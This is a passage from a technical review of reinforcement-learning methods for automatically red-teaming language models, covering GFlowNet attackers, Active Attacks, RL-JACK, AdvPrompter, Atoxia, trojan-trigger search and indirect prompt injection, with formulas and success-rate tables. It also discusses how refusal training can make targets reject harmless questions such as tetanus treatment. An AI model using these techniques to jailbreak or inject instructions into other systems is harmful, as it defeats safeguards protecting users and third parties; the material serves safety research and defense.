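### The trajectory-balance loss and the second stage

The attacker model learns these proportions by minimizing the trajectory-balance loss:

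$$\mathcal{L}(x) \;=\; \big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

$Z$ is a number that training adjusts along with the model's weights. At the optimum, it equals the total reward of all possible prompts. With just one prompt in each family, $Z$ is 1.5. If the model gives each prompt a probability of 0.5, the expression in brackets is −0.18 for the better prompt and +0.22 for the other, so the update raises the better prompt's probability and lowers the other's. At 0.6 and 0.4, both expressions are zero and training stops. The policy gradient alone would keep raising the better prompt's probability toward one.

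This is Guo and colleagues' multi-step equation applied to a whole text, with $\log Z$ as the value of the empty text and $\log R$ as the final reward. Like theirs, it works for any text, regardless of its source, so about half of the training prompts come from a replay buffer of prompts from earlier in training. The rest are new samples, some drawn at a higher or lower temperature than normal. A kind of prompt that the attacker model has almost stopped writing can still affect training through the buffer.

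Lee, Kim and colleagues found $\beta$ and $\gamma$ hard to balance, so they added a second stage. They collect the first-stage prompts with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100. Then they return to the attacker's starting model and fine-tune it to make those prompts likely, with equal weight on each. The final attacker model imitates the collected prompts and no longer samples in proportion to reward.

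### Success, variety and transfer

The researchers used the small GPT-2 as the attacker model and first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful prompts. For targets with safety training, the judge was Llama Guard, which reads the prompt and reply together. A prompt succeeded if its score was above 0.5. The table shows success rates for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, followed by the rates for the same prompts on three other models.

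| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The policy-gradient attacker generated almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on only one of the ten models in the transfer test, Mistral. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten to some extent. In a separate test, 65 per cent of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 also succeeded against GPT-4o.

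The second stage raised the success rate on Gemma from 11.6 to 85.2 per cent. Against Llama 2, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second took two, while PPO with novelty rewards took 103. The two-stage attacker succeeded with 62.7 per cent of its prompts, which had an average embedding distance of 0.68. To attack a different model, a researcher can rescore the stored prompts on it and repeat only the second stage.

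Most of the published prompts for safety-trained targets ask for help with something harmful, such as fraud or drugs, so in many of the successes the target answered a request it should have refused. Others look like false alarms, such as the score of 0.89 that Llama Guard gave to a business idea for selling canisters of oil at an airport.

An older classifier made worse errors as the judge. When the researchers trained the attacker model against Llama 2 using the hate-speech classifier that Hong and colleagues had used on Dolly, the attacker found requests that Llama 2 refused. The classifier scored four of these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less.

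To test whether the prompts help with repairs, Lee, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to refuse 1,024 prompts from each method. After tuning on the two-stage attacker's prompts, Gemma failed on 3.8 per cent of that attacker's prompts. After tuning on any other method's prompts, it failed on 81 to 92 per cent of them. A fairer test uses prompts from an untrained model that saw a few examples. Gemma failed on 1.7 per cent of these after tuning on the two-stage prompts, compared with 15 to 19 per cent for four of the five other sets. (The published row for the fifth appears to have two columns swapped.)

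### Why a KL penalty gives different results

Korbak and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty already spreads probability over many prompts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. The policy has to maximize

$$\sum_x \pi(x)R(x) \;-\; \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

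while its probabilities add up to one. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative for each $\pi(x)$ to zero gives

$$R(x) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ leads to the closed form:

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that no other policy does as well, and notes that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. Writing $J$ for the objective, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an exact formula for how far any other policy falls short:

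$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;=\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Raising the objective is therefore the same as moving closer to $\pi^*$.

If the reward is the average logarithm of toxicity and $\gamma$ = 1, the closed form is the distribution that Lee, Kim and colleagues aim for. They acknowledge in a footnote that, for sequences, training a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. So the different results can't come from the general form of the optimum, but they have several other possible causes.

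One possible cause of mode collapse is a small $\beta$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that under common settings the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs, so correct training should produce mode collapse. But a small $\beta$ would affect a GFlowNet with the same target just as much, so it doesn't explain a difference between the two training methods.

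Training can also stop far from the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimum gives every option some probability, as long as the reference model does. In practice, though, a policy-gradient attacker learns only from the prompts it currently writes. A prompt it writes once in a billion samples never earns a reward, so nothing raises its probability again. The replay buffer lets the GFlowNet recover prompts it would otherwise lose.

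The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. In that case, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small $\beta$ favors collapse. Suppose the best varied policy that a network can learn succeeds 90 per cent of the time and has a KL divergence of 1, while repeating one prompt always succeeds but has a divergence of 8. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the varied policy scores 0.80 and the repetitive one 0.20. At $\beta$ = 0.01, the repetitive policy scores higher, with 0.92 against 0.89.

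Lee, Kim and colleagues' evidence best fits the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter. When they tried to collect prompts for the second stage, PPO with novelty rewards found none that worked on Llama 2, while the GFlowNet found 9,021. However, the two methods differed in their rewards, losses and sources of training text. Finding no attacks is also a different failure from mode collapse.

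### How the naturalness term narrows the search

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, repeated the comparison with an attacker and a target model of 1.5 billion parameters each. They generated 1,024 prompts with each method and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. The number of groups measures how many different attacks the method found.

| Method | Success rate | Different attacks |
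|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The GFlowNet found more kinds of attack than PPO at the same success rate. But its roughly 960 successful prompts fell into fewer groups than the about 26 successful prompts from few-shot prompting, which involved no training. Kwon and colleagues describe their GFlowNet baseline as the trajectory-balance method with a replay buffer and don't mention the second stage, so the full two-stage method might have done better.

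Part of their remedy removes $Z$, which is hard to learn. Comparing two prompts cancels it:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2) \;=\; \Big[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big]^2$$

They also replaced the naturalness factor with a cutoff. A prompt gets no reward if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average, and wording that is more natural than the cutoff requires doesn't increase the reward. The next table shows how many different attacks each combination found.

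| Naturalness requirement | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Cutoff on the whole text's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Cutoff on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Without any requirement, both versions wrote gibberish that earned small rewards from the judge. Multiplying by the reference probability prevented this but kept the search close to what the reference model already writes. Replacing that factor with a cutoff raised the count from 14 to 67 with the same loss, whereas changing only the loss raised it to 20. The factor, which KL-penalized reinforcement learning and the original GFlowNet share, therefore seems to restrict variety more than the choice between these two losses does.

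The pairwise form isn't essential either. Using the batch average in place of $\log Z$ found 106 attacks, almost as many as the 108 found by comparing pairs. But comparing pairs makes it possible to ignore those whose rewards hardly differ, which raised the count to 121 and the success rate from 82.9 to 92.2 per cent.

### Taking the reward away from known attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that a GFlowNet attacker still concentrated on easy attacks. Against one target, all of its published prompts were questions about how to find out where somebody lives. The wording varied enough to give a fairly high embedding distance, but the harm was the same.

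Their solution is to change the target during training. Every 1,000 steps, they do the following:

1. Collect the prompts that have worked so far and have the target write a refusal to each.
2. Fine-tune the target on these refusals.
3. Reset the attacker model to its starting weights and empty the replay buffer.

Suppose prompts about home addresses score 0.9 and prompts about fraud score 0.6, and the reference model considers both equally likely. Yun and colleagues use the closed form with the toxicity probability as the reward and $\beta$ = 0.1, which gives the two kinds weights of $e^9$ and $e^6$, so 95 per cent of the prompts are about addresses and 5 per cent are about fraud. If safety-tuning lowers the address score to 0.02, the weight for addresses falls from about 8,100 to 1.2, and fraud gets 99.7 per cent of the prompts although its own score hasn't changed. The reset matters because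 the old attacker model would start out writing mostly about addresses.

After the last round, the researchers fine-tune a final attacker model on the prompts from all rounds. They then tune a fresh copy of the target on 1,024 of the final attacker's prompts, so the last round doesn't dominate. Unlike methods that train attacker and defender together, this method changes the target mainly to redirect the attacker.

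The next table gives defense rates, the share of attack prompts whose replies Llama Guard 2 classified as safe. The rates are averages over four target models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with three runs per model.

| Target tuned on prompts from | All six attack methods | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 39.6% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Policy gradient | 81.5% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
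| PPO with novelty rewards | 82.9% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The top row shows that Active Attacks succeeds slightly less often than the ordinary GFlowNet against an untuned target, but its prompts are better training data. Tuning on them also protected larger models that weren't used in the search. Llama 3.3 70B had a defense rate of 99.3 per cent after tuning on these prompts, compared with 70.5 per cent after tuning on the GFlowNet's. The extra fine-tuning added 1 hour and 18 minutes to 22 and a half hours, an increase of 5.8 per cent.

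Yun and colleagues claim a more than 400-fold improvement, from 0.07 to 31.28 per cent, but the two figures come from different attacks on different models. On one of the targets, 31.28 per cent of the new attacks got past a model tuned on GFlowNet prompts, and 0.07 per cent of GFlowNet attacks got past a model tuned on the new ones. The smaller figure represents about two successful prompts in total across three runs of 1,024, so a few more successes would have cut the ratio sharply.

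Another weakness of the near-perfect defense rates is that a target that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Llama Guard 2 classifies specialized medical advice as harmful, and one of the published attacks is an ordinary question about treating tetanus. The procedure trains the target to refuse such questions. Yun and colleagues checked six general benchmarks and found little change, but those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model refuses harmless requests. Llama Guard 2 also assigned the harm categories that they used to measure variety, so the tetanus question counts as evidence of broader coverage.

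### Attacks in Turkish

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied the two-stage method to newer models and to Turkish. The attacker was Qwen3 1.7B, the target was Gemma 3 4B and the main judge was Qwen3Guard. They started with Lee, Kim and colleagues' prompts, removed near-duplicates until 2,500 were left, and added 600 of their own that try to manipulate the target. They translated all 3,100 prompts into Turkish for the Turkish attacker.

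In the reported comparison, supervised fine-tuning alone gave a success rate of 8 per cent, and adding both GFlowNet stages raised it to 79 per cent. The attacks also became more varied, with the average similarity between prompts falling from 0.62 to 0.54. As in the earlier experiments, the same judge supplied the reward and counted the successes.

The Turkish attacks succeeded more often than the English ones against Gemma 3 4B, but they resembled one another more. Against Gemma 3 12B, the English attacks worked about as well as before, while the Turkish ones succeeded much less often. Ozcam and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of variety in the Turkish prompts, but the larger model may also be better at recognizing harmful requests in Turkish. Testing it on direct Turkish translations of the English attacks would help separate the two explanations.

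## How jailbreaking differs: answers to harmful questions

Most of the published prompts that Lee, Kim and colleagues' attacker model generated for safety-trained targets are requests for help with something harmful. The attacker model generated these requests itself, and any request would do as long as the judge gave the exchange a high score. In a jailbreak, the attacker starts with a particular harmful question and has to find wording that gets it answered.

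In *RL-JACK*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning for jailbreaking and explained how their aim differs from that of Perez, Hong and their colleagues. They made the same distinction in *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024), which presents a closely related system, RLbreaker.

### Three aims as formulas

An attacker who wants a classifier to choose the class $c$ looks for a text $x$ that makes this class as probable as possible:

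$$\max_{x}\; p(c \mid x)$$

A search for toxic replies has no class to aim for. The attacker model $\pi$ writes a prompt $x$, the target returns a reply $y$, and training maximizes the average score of the replies:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y)]$$

No question appears in this formula, so the attacker model can choose the subject as well as the wording. Jailbreaking adds a fixed list $Q$ of harmful questions:

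$$\max_{x}\; M(q, y), \quad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x), \quad \text{for every } q \in Q$$

$M$ measures how fully the reply answers the original question $q$, even if the prompt $x$ looks nothing like $q$.

This changes how much an attacker gains from a single weakness. Suppose the target always gives a harmful reply to one particular request and refuses 99 others. An attacker model searching for any harmful reply can send that one request every time and always succeed. A jailbreaker who sends it for all 100 questions gets an answer to only one of them. A jailbreaking attacker can still undergo mode collapse by disguising every question in the same way, but it can't collapse onto the easiest question.

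### Four replies to one question

One of the harmful questions in *RL-JACK* is how to develop an app that encourages dangerous driving. The table shows scores for four possible replies, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The middle columns show scores from two judges that someone searching for bad replies might use as $R$, and the last column shows $M$.

| Reply | Toxic language | Harmful content of any kind | Answer to the question |
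|---|---|---|---|
| A polite refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An insult | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Calm instructions for a different crime | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A calm and correct answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When a target model is asked a harmful question, a toxicity classifier counts an insult as a success but not a correct answer, and a jailbreak judge does the reverse. If an attacker model could elicit either response equally easily, the toxicity reward would train it to elicit insults. A broader judge of harm also accepts the correct answer, but it gives the same reward for harmful instructions that don't answer the question.

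Chen and colleagues count a harmful reply as a failed attack if it is unrelated to the request. They also count a reply as a failure if it goes along with the request but changes its subject, such as by giving steps for an app that promotes healthy lifestyles.

Relevance is harder to judge than these examples suggest. In one example of a harmful but unrelated reply, the question is how to hack into a government database, and the reply gives steps to exploit vulnerabilities in a software system. Attackers break into databases that way, so another judge could reasonably call this a partial answer. The RLbreaker paper uses a clearer example, in which the reply is about a sensor system.

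### How RL-JACK rewards an answer

The attacker models in the earlier sections mostly write their prompts token by token. RL-JACK's policy instead reads the current prompt and picks one of ten ways to rewrite it, and a separate language model, the helper, does the rewriting. The target replies to the new prompt, the policy gets a reward based on the reply, and then it chooses again, for at most five rounds. RLbreaker works in much the same way with five kinds of edit.

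This makes the search much smaller than choosing from a whole vocabulary at every token. With ten options in each of five rounds, the policy has only 100,000 sequences to choose from, although the helper can turn each one into many different prompts.

The simplest version of $M$ checks whether the reply contains a refusal phrase. Almost every reply does early in training, so the policy learns little. The check also counts an off-topic reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model without safety training answer each training question. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the target's reply and this reference answer. A score above 0.75 counts as a success and ends the attempt.

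They acknowledge that this measure separates refusals from answers poorly. In their example, a one-line refusal has a similarity of about 0.6 to the reference answer, only 0.15 below the threshold. A good answer that differs from the reference can also score too low. The published results also suggest that the measure separates the two poorly. With the same helper, the attack got past the refusal-phrase check for 90 per cent of the questions against Vicuna 7B and 55 per cent against Llama 2 7B, but the average similarity was almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.71.

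The high score for refusals can also make failing more rewarding than succeeding. RL-JACK trains the policy to maximize the total reward over all rounds, and a success ends the attempt. Five refusals at 0.6 each add up to 3.0, while an immediate success earns only 0.8. The stated objective therefore favors failing five times, unless each reward counts for less than about a quarter of the one before. The trained policy did clearly better than random choices, so training can't simply have followed this incentive.

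Similarity also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, though correct answers are the goal in both papers. If the reference answer is wrong, a target that makes the same mistake gets a high reward. After training, the researchers used a GPT model to judge whether the target had answered the question. This tests relevance better but still depends on the GPT model's knowledge.

*RL-JACK* presents reinforcement learning as a deterministic search, in contrast to genetic methods, which change prompts at random. It supports this by proving that on a simple grid, a search that always moves toward the goal needs at most a third as many steps as a random one. But the proof assumes the goal's location is given, while a policy has to learn it through random trials. The RLbreaker paper calls the same idea "guided" search, which is a more accurate term.

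### Did the earlier attacks ignore the question?

Chen and colleagues didn't compare RLbreaker with the attacks by Perez, Hong and their colleagues because the goals differ. They write that the earlier attacks forced models to produce toxic replies "even for benign queries", which is only partly right.

In the DeepMind experiment, the attacker model wrote the whole query rather than adding something to a separate harmless one. The question mattered a great deal, because the model was trained to find questions that drew offensive replies more often. The reward did not require the questions to be harmless, and up to 19 per cent of those from reinforcement learning were offensive. Still, many offensive replies followed harmless questions, an outcome that a jailbreak by definition doesn't aim for.

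The film-review experiment by Hong and colleagues fits the description better, because the target received the opening of a real review plus a few added words. Their experiments with instructions were closer to DeepMind's because the attacker model wrote the whole instruction.

Both groups searched for any prompt, harmless or not, that draws a toxic reply. The phrase "regardless of the query" better describes a universal attack, such as Guo and colleagues' hypothesis, which got the same label when paired with nearly every premise.

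Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, state the difference without this problem. They say Perez and colleagues looked for any prompt that leads to an offensive reply, whereas their own aim is to make the target carry out a specific harmful instruction.

### Who gets hurt

A chatbot that insults someone who asked a polite question harms the user, while one that explains to a fraudster how to steal personal data gives the user what they wanted and harms other people. The fraudster will also keep trying. RLbreaker reflects this by counting an attack as failed only after several starting prompts, each with up to five rounds of edits, have all failed. For accidental toxicity, the chance that one ordinary question gets a toxic answer is more informative than the chance that at least one of many attempts does.

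The two kinds of victim don't correspond exactly to the two aims. Perez and colleagues begin their paper with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The text was toxic, but users elicited it on purpose and other people had to read it. So Perez and colleagues wanted their hardest test questions to represent hostile users as well.

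The harm from a jailbreak also depends on the quality of the answer. A recipe has to be correct to help someone commit a crime, unlike an insult, which hurts whether or not it is accurate. The jailbreak also adds little if the answer is easy to find elsewhere. RL-JACK's training questions are an extreme case, because a model without safety training had already answered all of them to provide the reference answers.

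### What the judge has to read

$R(y)$ depends only on the reply, which may be enough to detect crude insults but isn't always enough, even for offensive language. Perez and colleagues included the conversation so far in their judge's input after finding that Perspective and similar classifiers, which ignored this context, were inaccurate.

A jailbreak judge needs the original question to decide whether a reply answers it. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a toxicity classifier can't make this decision, because a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can be neutral in tone. All six judges in that study take as input the reply and either the original question or a description of the harmful behavior. They don't need the disguised prompt, which might mislead them.

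Mu compared them on two sets of replies that people had labeled. One set had 330 replies, none of them plain refusals, and 73 were successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5 per cent of these replies correctly, but only 64.7 per cent of the replies it flagged were real successes. The published scores imply that it flagged about 85 replies, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18. It would have put the jailbreak success rate at 26 per cent, not far from the true 22 per cent, because many of its false alarms and misses cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out in training, because an attacker model would get a reward for each of the 30 false alarms.

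The best judge, JADES, splits the harmful question into smaller questions with different weights and scores the reply on each. Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reply omits the first part, half answers the second and fully answers the third. The total is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. JADES counts a score above 0.25 as partial success and one above 0.75 as full success. An insult would score close to zero, since it answers none of the parts. JADES wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the failed attacks in the set of 330 and 5.8 per cent in the other set. It came first on both, but its lead on the other set is weaker evidence because the same researchers built both JADES and that set.

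### Refusals, filters and better answers

The target of a jailbreak should have refused, so the obvious remedy seems to be the one Chen and colleagues suggest, which is fine-tuning it to refuse the prompts that their system finds. Refusal is usually the wrong remedy for a toxic reply to a harmless question. Someone who asks a chatbot what it would do if it were invisible should get an inoffensive answer, and a model trained to refuse such questions becomes less useful without learning to be polite. It makes more sense to train the model on good replies or to remove the training text from which it learned the bad ones. In longer conversations that DeepMind generated, offensive replies tended to lead to more offensive replies, so Perez and colleagues also recommend ending such conversations early.

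An output filter can help against both insults and jailbreaks. A filter for insults can often classify the reply on its own, and the chatbot can then generate another reply that still answers the user. A filter for jailbreaks has to detect dangerous information in calm, helpful prose. It also has less information than the judges in Mu's study, because in live use it receives the disguised prompt and the reply but not the original question. It doesn't need that question, though, if it can detect that the instructions are dangerous. It should block them even if they describe the wrong crime and so fail as a jailbreak.

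Chen and colleagues left output filters out of their tests because open models in 2024 rarely came with them. The targets, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are also long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about chatbots that now run behind such filters.

### Methods that start from an answer

Some attackers begin with the reply they want and look for a question. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Atoxia*, gave their attacker model a toxic answer $y^*$. It wrote a question $x$ and the first words of a reply, $y_{\text{pre}}$, and the target had to continue from there. The reward is the log-probability of the given answer:

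$$r(x, y_{\text{pre}}) \;=\; \log p_{\text{target}}(y^* \mid x, y_{\text{pre}})$$

They trained the attacker model with this reward and a KL penalty. The attacker model can learn even if the target doesn't write the toxic answer. For example, a prompt that raises the answer's probability from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-50}$ increases the reward by 23, although in practice the target would still never write it. The early rewards are therefore not all zero, but computing the reward requires access to the target's probabilities, and it favors the exact wording of the given answer over its meaning.

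The answer largely determines which aim Atoxia serves. If the answer gives instructions for fraud, the question most likely to precede it is a request for those instructions, and the result resembles a jailbreak. If the answer is an insult, a harmless question may elicit it just as well. Du and colleagues compared Atoxia with jailbreak methods on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. On harmful replies taken from a collection of conversations, they reported only Atoxia's results because they considered those data outside the jailbreaking task. They used the same training method and reward for both.

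On the conversation data, Atoxia's first attempt succeeded 15.0 to 41.5 per cent of the time, depending on the target. GPT-4o judged whether the reply was toxic, not whether it matched the given answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well Atoxia draws out specific answers, which it was built to do. Atoxia is also a better test of deliberate misuse than of accidents, because the attacker model controls the start of the chatbot's reply and ordinary users don't.

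The keyword check that Du and colleagues used on AdvBench gave much higher success rates than a judge did. When they tested GPT-4o with attacks trained against Llama 2, 41.4 per cent of first attempts succeeded according to the keyword check and 25.0 per cent according to the judge.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Driven LLM Agent for Automated Attacks on LLMs*, went further and tried to make the target model produce a particular string of words. Their method, RLTA, rewards a prompt according to the BLEU overlap between the target's output and the chosen string. They contrast this precise control with Perez and colleagues' search for any harmful content, and call the attack jailbreaking when the chosen string is harmful. Trained attacker models based on Llama 3 scored 0.75 to 0.80 against three chatbots.

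But the reward doesn't depend on how the string got there. A prompt that contains a threat and tells the chatbot to repeat it would get the full reward, though the user would learn nothing new and would hardly be surprised. For the same reason, RLTA doesn't need a harmful question, so the jailbreaking formula would have no $q$ to answer.

RLTA's other experiment involved trojans rather than harmful content. A *trojan* is a hidden trigger planted in a model to make it produce a fixed output. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker model the outputs of 100 trojans and had it look for the triggers. The best version found prompts that produced nearly the right outputs (an overlap of 0.94), but the prompts were mostly different from the real triggers (an overlap of only 0.15).

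### Jailbreaks without reinforcement learning

AdvPrompter is a jailbreak method that takes a harmful instruction and adds an ending to it. The researchers trained it by alternating between searching for readable endings that work and fine-tuning the generator to write similar ones. Once trained, it takes one or two seconds per prompt, while methods that start a new search for each prompt take from 20 minutes to several hours.

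Paulus and colleagues also tried PPO. It eventually got past the target's refusal for a single instruction, but did worse than their own method, AdvPrompter, across the whole training set. They point out that when developers use reinforcement learning on chatbots, most of the model's replies are good to begin with, whereas almost nothing an attacker model writes at first works. To address this, RL-JACK limits the policy to a few choices, and AdvPrompter searches for good examples first.

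AdvPrompter's training goal is looser than its stated aim. Training raises the probability that the target opens by agreeing to the request, with the most weight on the first few words. Chen and colleagues rejected this kind of reward because the text after such an opening is often unrelated to the question. One of AdvPrompter's published successes supports their objection. Asked for a program to take over household devices, the target starts telling a story about a programmer, and the printed excerpt contains no program.

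*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in yet another way. It describes an attack on models that read images as well as text. The attack uses gradients to make small changes to an image so that the model adds a toxic word to a harmless beginning, for example by completing "Humans need" with an insult. Earlier image attacks had trained on sentences that were toxic from the start, and Kim and colleagues suspected that these attacks only helped the model continue in the same tone. With an unaltered image, two models almost never continued harmfully from the least toxic beginnings, but did so about 20 per cent of the time from the most toxic ones.

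The same image works with any text, so the phrase "regardless of the query" describes this attack better than the work RL-JACK applied it to. The tests are harder to categorize. Four of the five test sets consist of harmful requests that are "benign" only in their wording, and a toxicity classifier flagged between 1.5 and 4.0 per cent of them. Toxicity classifiers also scored many of the replies, so an insult in response to a request for bomb-making instructions would count as a successful jailbreak, although it would fail RL-JACK's criterion.

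The table shows what each attacker starts with and what its training rewards.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' hypothesis | A class | The probability of that class |
| Perez and colleagues | Nothing specific | An offensive reply |
| Hong and colleagues, film reviews | The opening of a review | A toxic continuation |
| RL-JACK | A harmful question | Similarity to a reference answer |
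| AdvPrompter | A harmful instruction | The probability that the target agrees |
| Atoxia | A toxic answer | The probability of that answer |
| RLTA, harmful strings | A string of words | Overlap with that string |
| Benign-to-toxic | Harmless text and toxic words | The probability of those words |

### What papers now call a jailbreak

Researchers who study jailbreak measurement have mostly moved toward a stricter definition than RL-JACK's. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) requires a reply to be relevant to the harmful intent and to give detailed, accurate guidance, with a separate category for replies that miss the subject. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) also checks facts against reliable evidence and checks whether the steps would work in the order given. It places this standard at one end of a range, and at the other end any reply that isn't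 a refusal counts, even if it is wrong, because the model has broken its developer's rules.

A developer who wants to know whether the model follows its rules should count every failure to refuse, while someone estimating how much a criminal could gain should count only answers that would work. It is a mistake to measure one and draw conclusions about the other.

Other work uses "jailbreak" for almost any harmful output. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if at least two detection methods classify it as harmful, so a harmful reply can count even if it is on a different subject from the request.

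RL-JACK's distinction therefore still holds for the objectives, but readers can no longer tell from the word "jailbreak" which objective a paper used. The experiment has to fix the harmful question in advance, and the judge has to compare the reply with that question. Even this test doesn't cover prompt injection, where the instruction the model follows may itself be harmless.

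## Attackers trained alongside the models they test

A prompt injection gets a model to follow an outsider's instruction. For instance, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarize a web page that contains an instruction to add a certain link to the answer. Adding the link is harmless, and it would be correct if the user had asked for it, so a classifier that reads only the reply can't tell whether the attack worked. Training an attacker model to write prompt injections therefore requires a different test for each instruction.

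This example is an *indirect* injection because the text arrives in something the assistant reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or a file. In a *direct* injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules through their own message.

### Writing each goal together with its test

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first use a language model to write many different goals. They then use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to reach whichever goal it is given.

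For prompt injection, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction and a criterion for each goal. For example, if the instruction is to persuade the user to exercise every day, the criterion is that the text urges daily exercise. The attacker model receives the instruction and a plain example attack, which rarely works. Another language model then answers a yes-or-no question about whether the target's reply meets the criterion, and the probability of "yes" is the reward for success.

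Perez and colleagues had to trade variety in the attacks against their success rate. Beutel and colleagues get variety from prompting and use reinforcement learning only to make the attacks succeed. Because each goal has its own test, the attacker model gains little from repeating the same subject.

The attacker model makes five attempts in a row at the same goal, and each time it sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. The reward for an attempt is a product:

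$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{style}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ keeps the first attempt close to the example attack, and $R_{\text{style}}$ rewards later attempts for differing from earlier ones. $R_{\text{length}}$ cuts the reward for long attacks by up to half, because adding arbitrary text is an easy way to make an attack look different. The terms are multiplied, whereas Hong and colleagues' objective adds them, so a failed attempt gets almost no reward, however new it is.

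### Rewarding a new style instead of a new subject

An ordinary embedding mixes what an attack is about with how it goes about it. If the reward simply favored distance from earlier attempts, the attacker model could earn it by drifting to another subject and keeping the same trick. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the subject from the embedding before comparing attacks. They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch, find the directions that these span, and subtract the part of each new attack's embedding that lies in those directions. What is left, $\phi_{\text{style}}$, goes into the reward:

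$$R_{\text{style}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\; \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the new attack, the $p_t$ are the earlier attempts, and sim is cosine similarity. Because the formula takes the maximum, one close match among the earlier attempts is enough to remove the reward.

Suppose an embedding has four numbers, two for subject and two for style, and the earlier attempt is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0).

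| New attack | Embedding | Reward from the whole embedding | Reward from the style part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, new style | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 1 |
| New subject, same style | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0 |

A reward based on the whole embedding favors changing the subject, while one based on only the style part favors changing the method. But the comparison covers only attempts at the same goal, so the attacker model could reuse the same five styles for every goal without losing reward.

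### What the attacker model did with its goals

The attacker model was about the size of GPT-3.5 and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. For prompt injection, the researchers trained the attacker on text inserted into web pages and tested it on text inserted into the results of function calls, which are requests that a model sends to other software. For jailbreaking, they turned a public collection of harmful requests into goals. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal and, for the trained methods, three training runs. Higher style diversity means more variety.

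| Method | Injection success | Injection style diversity | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | not applicable | not applicable | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven (Hong and colleagues) | not applicable | not applicable | 69% | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
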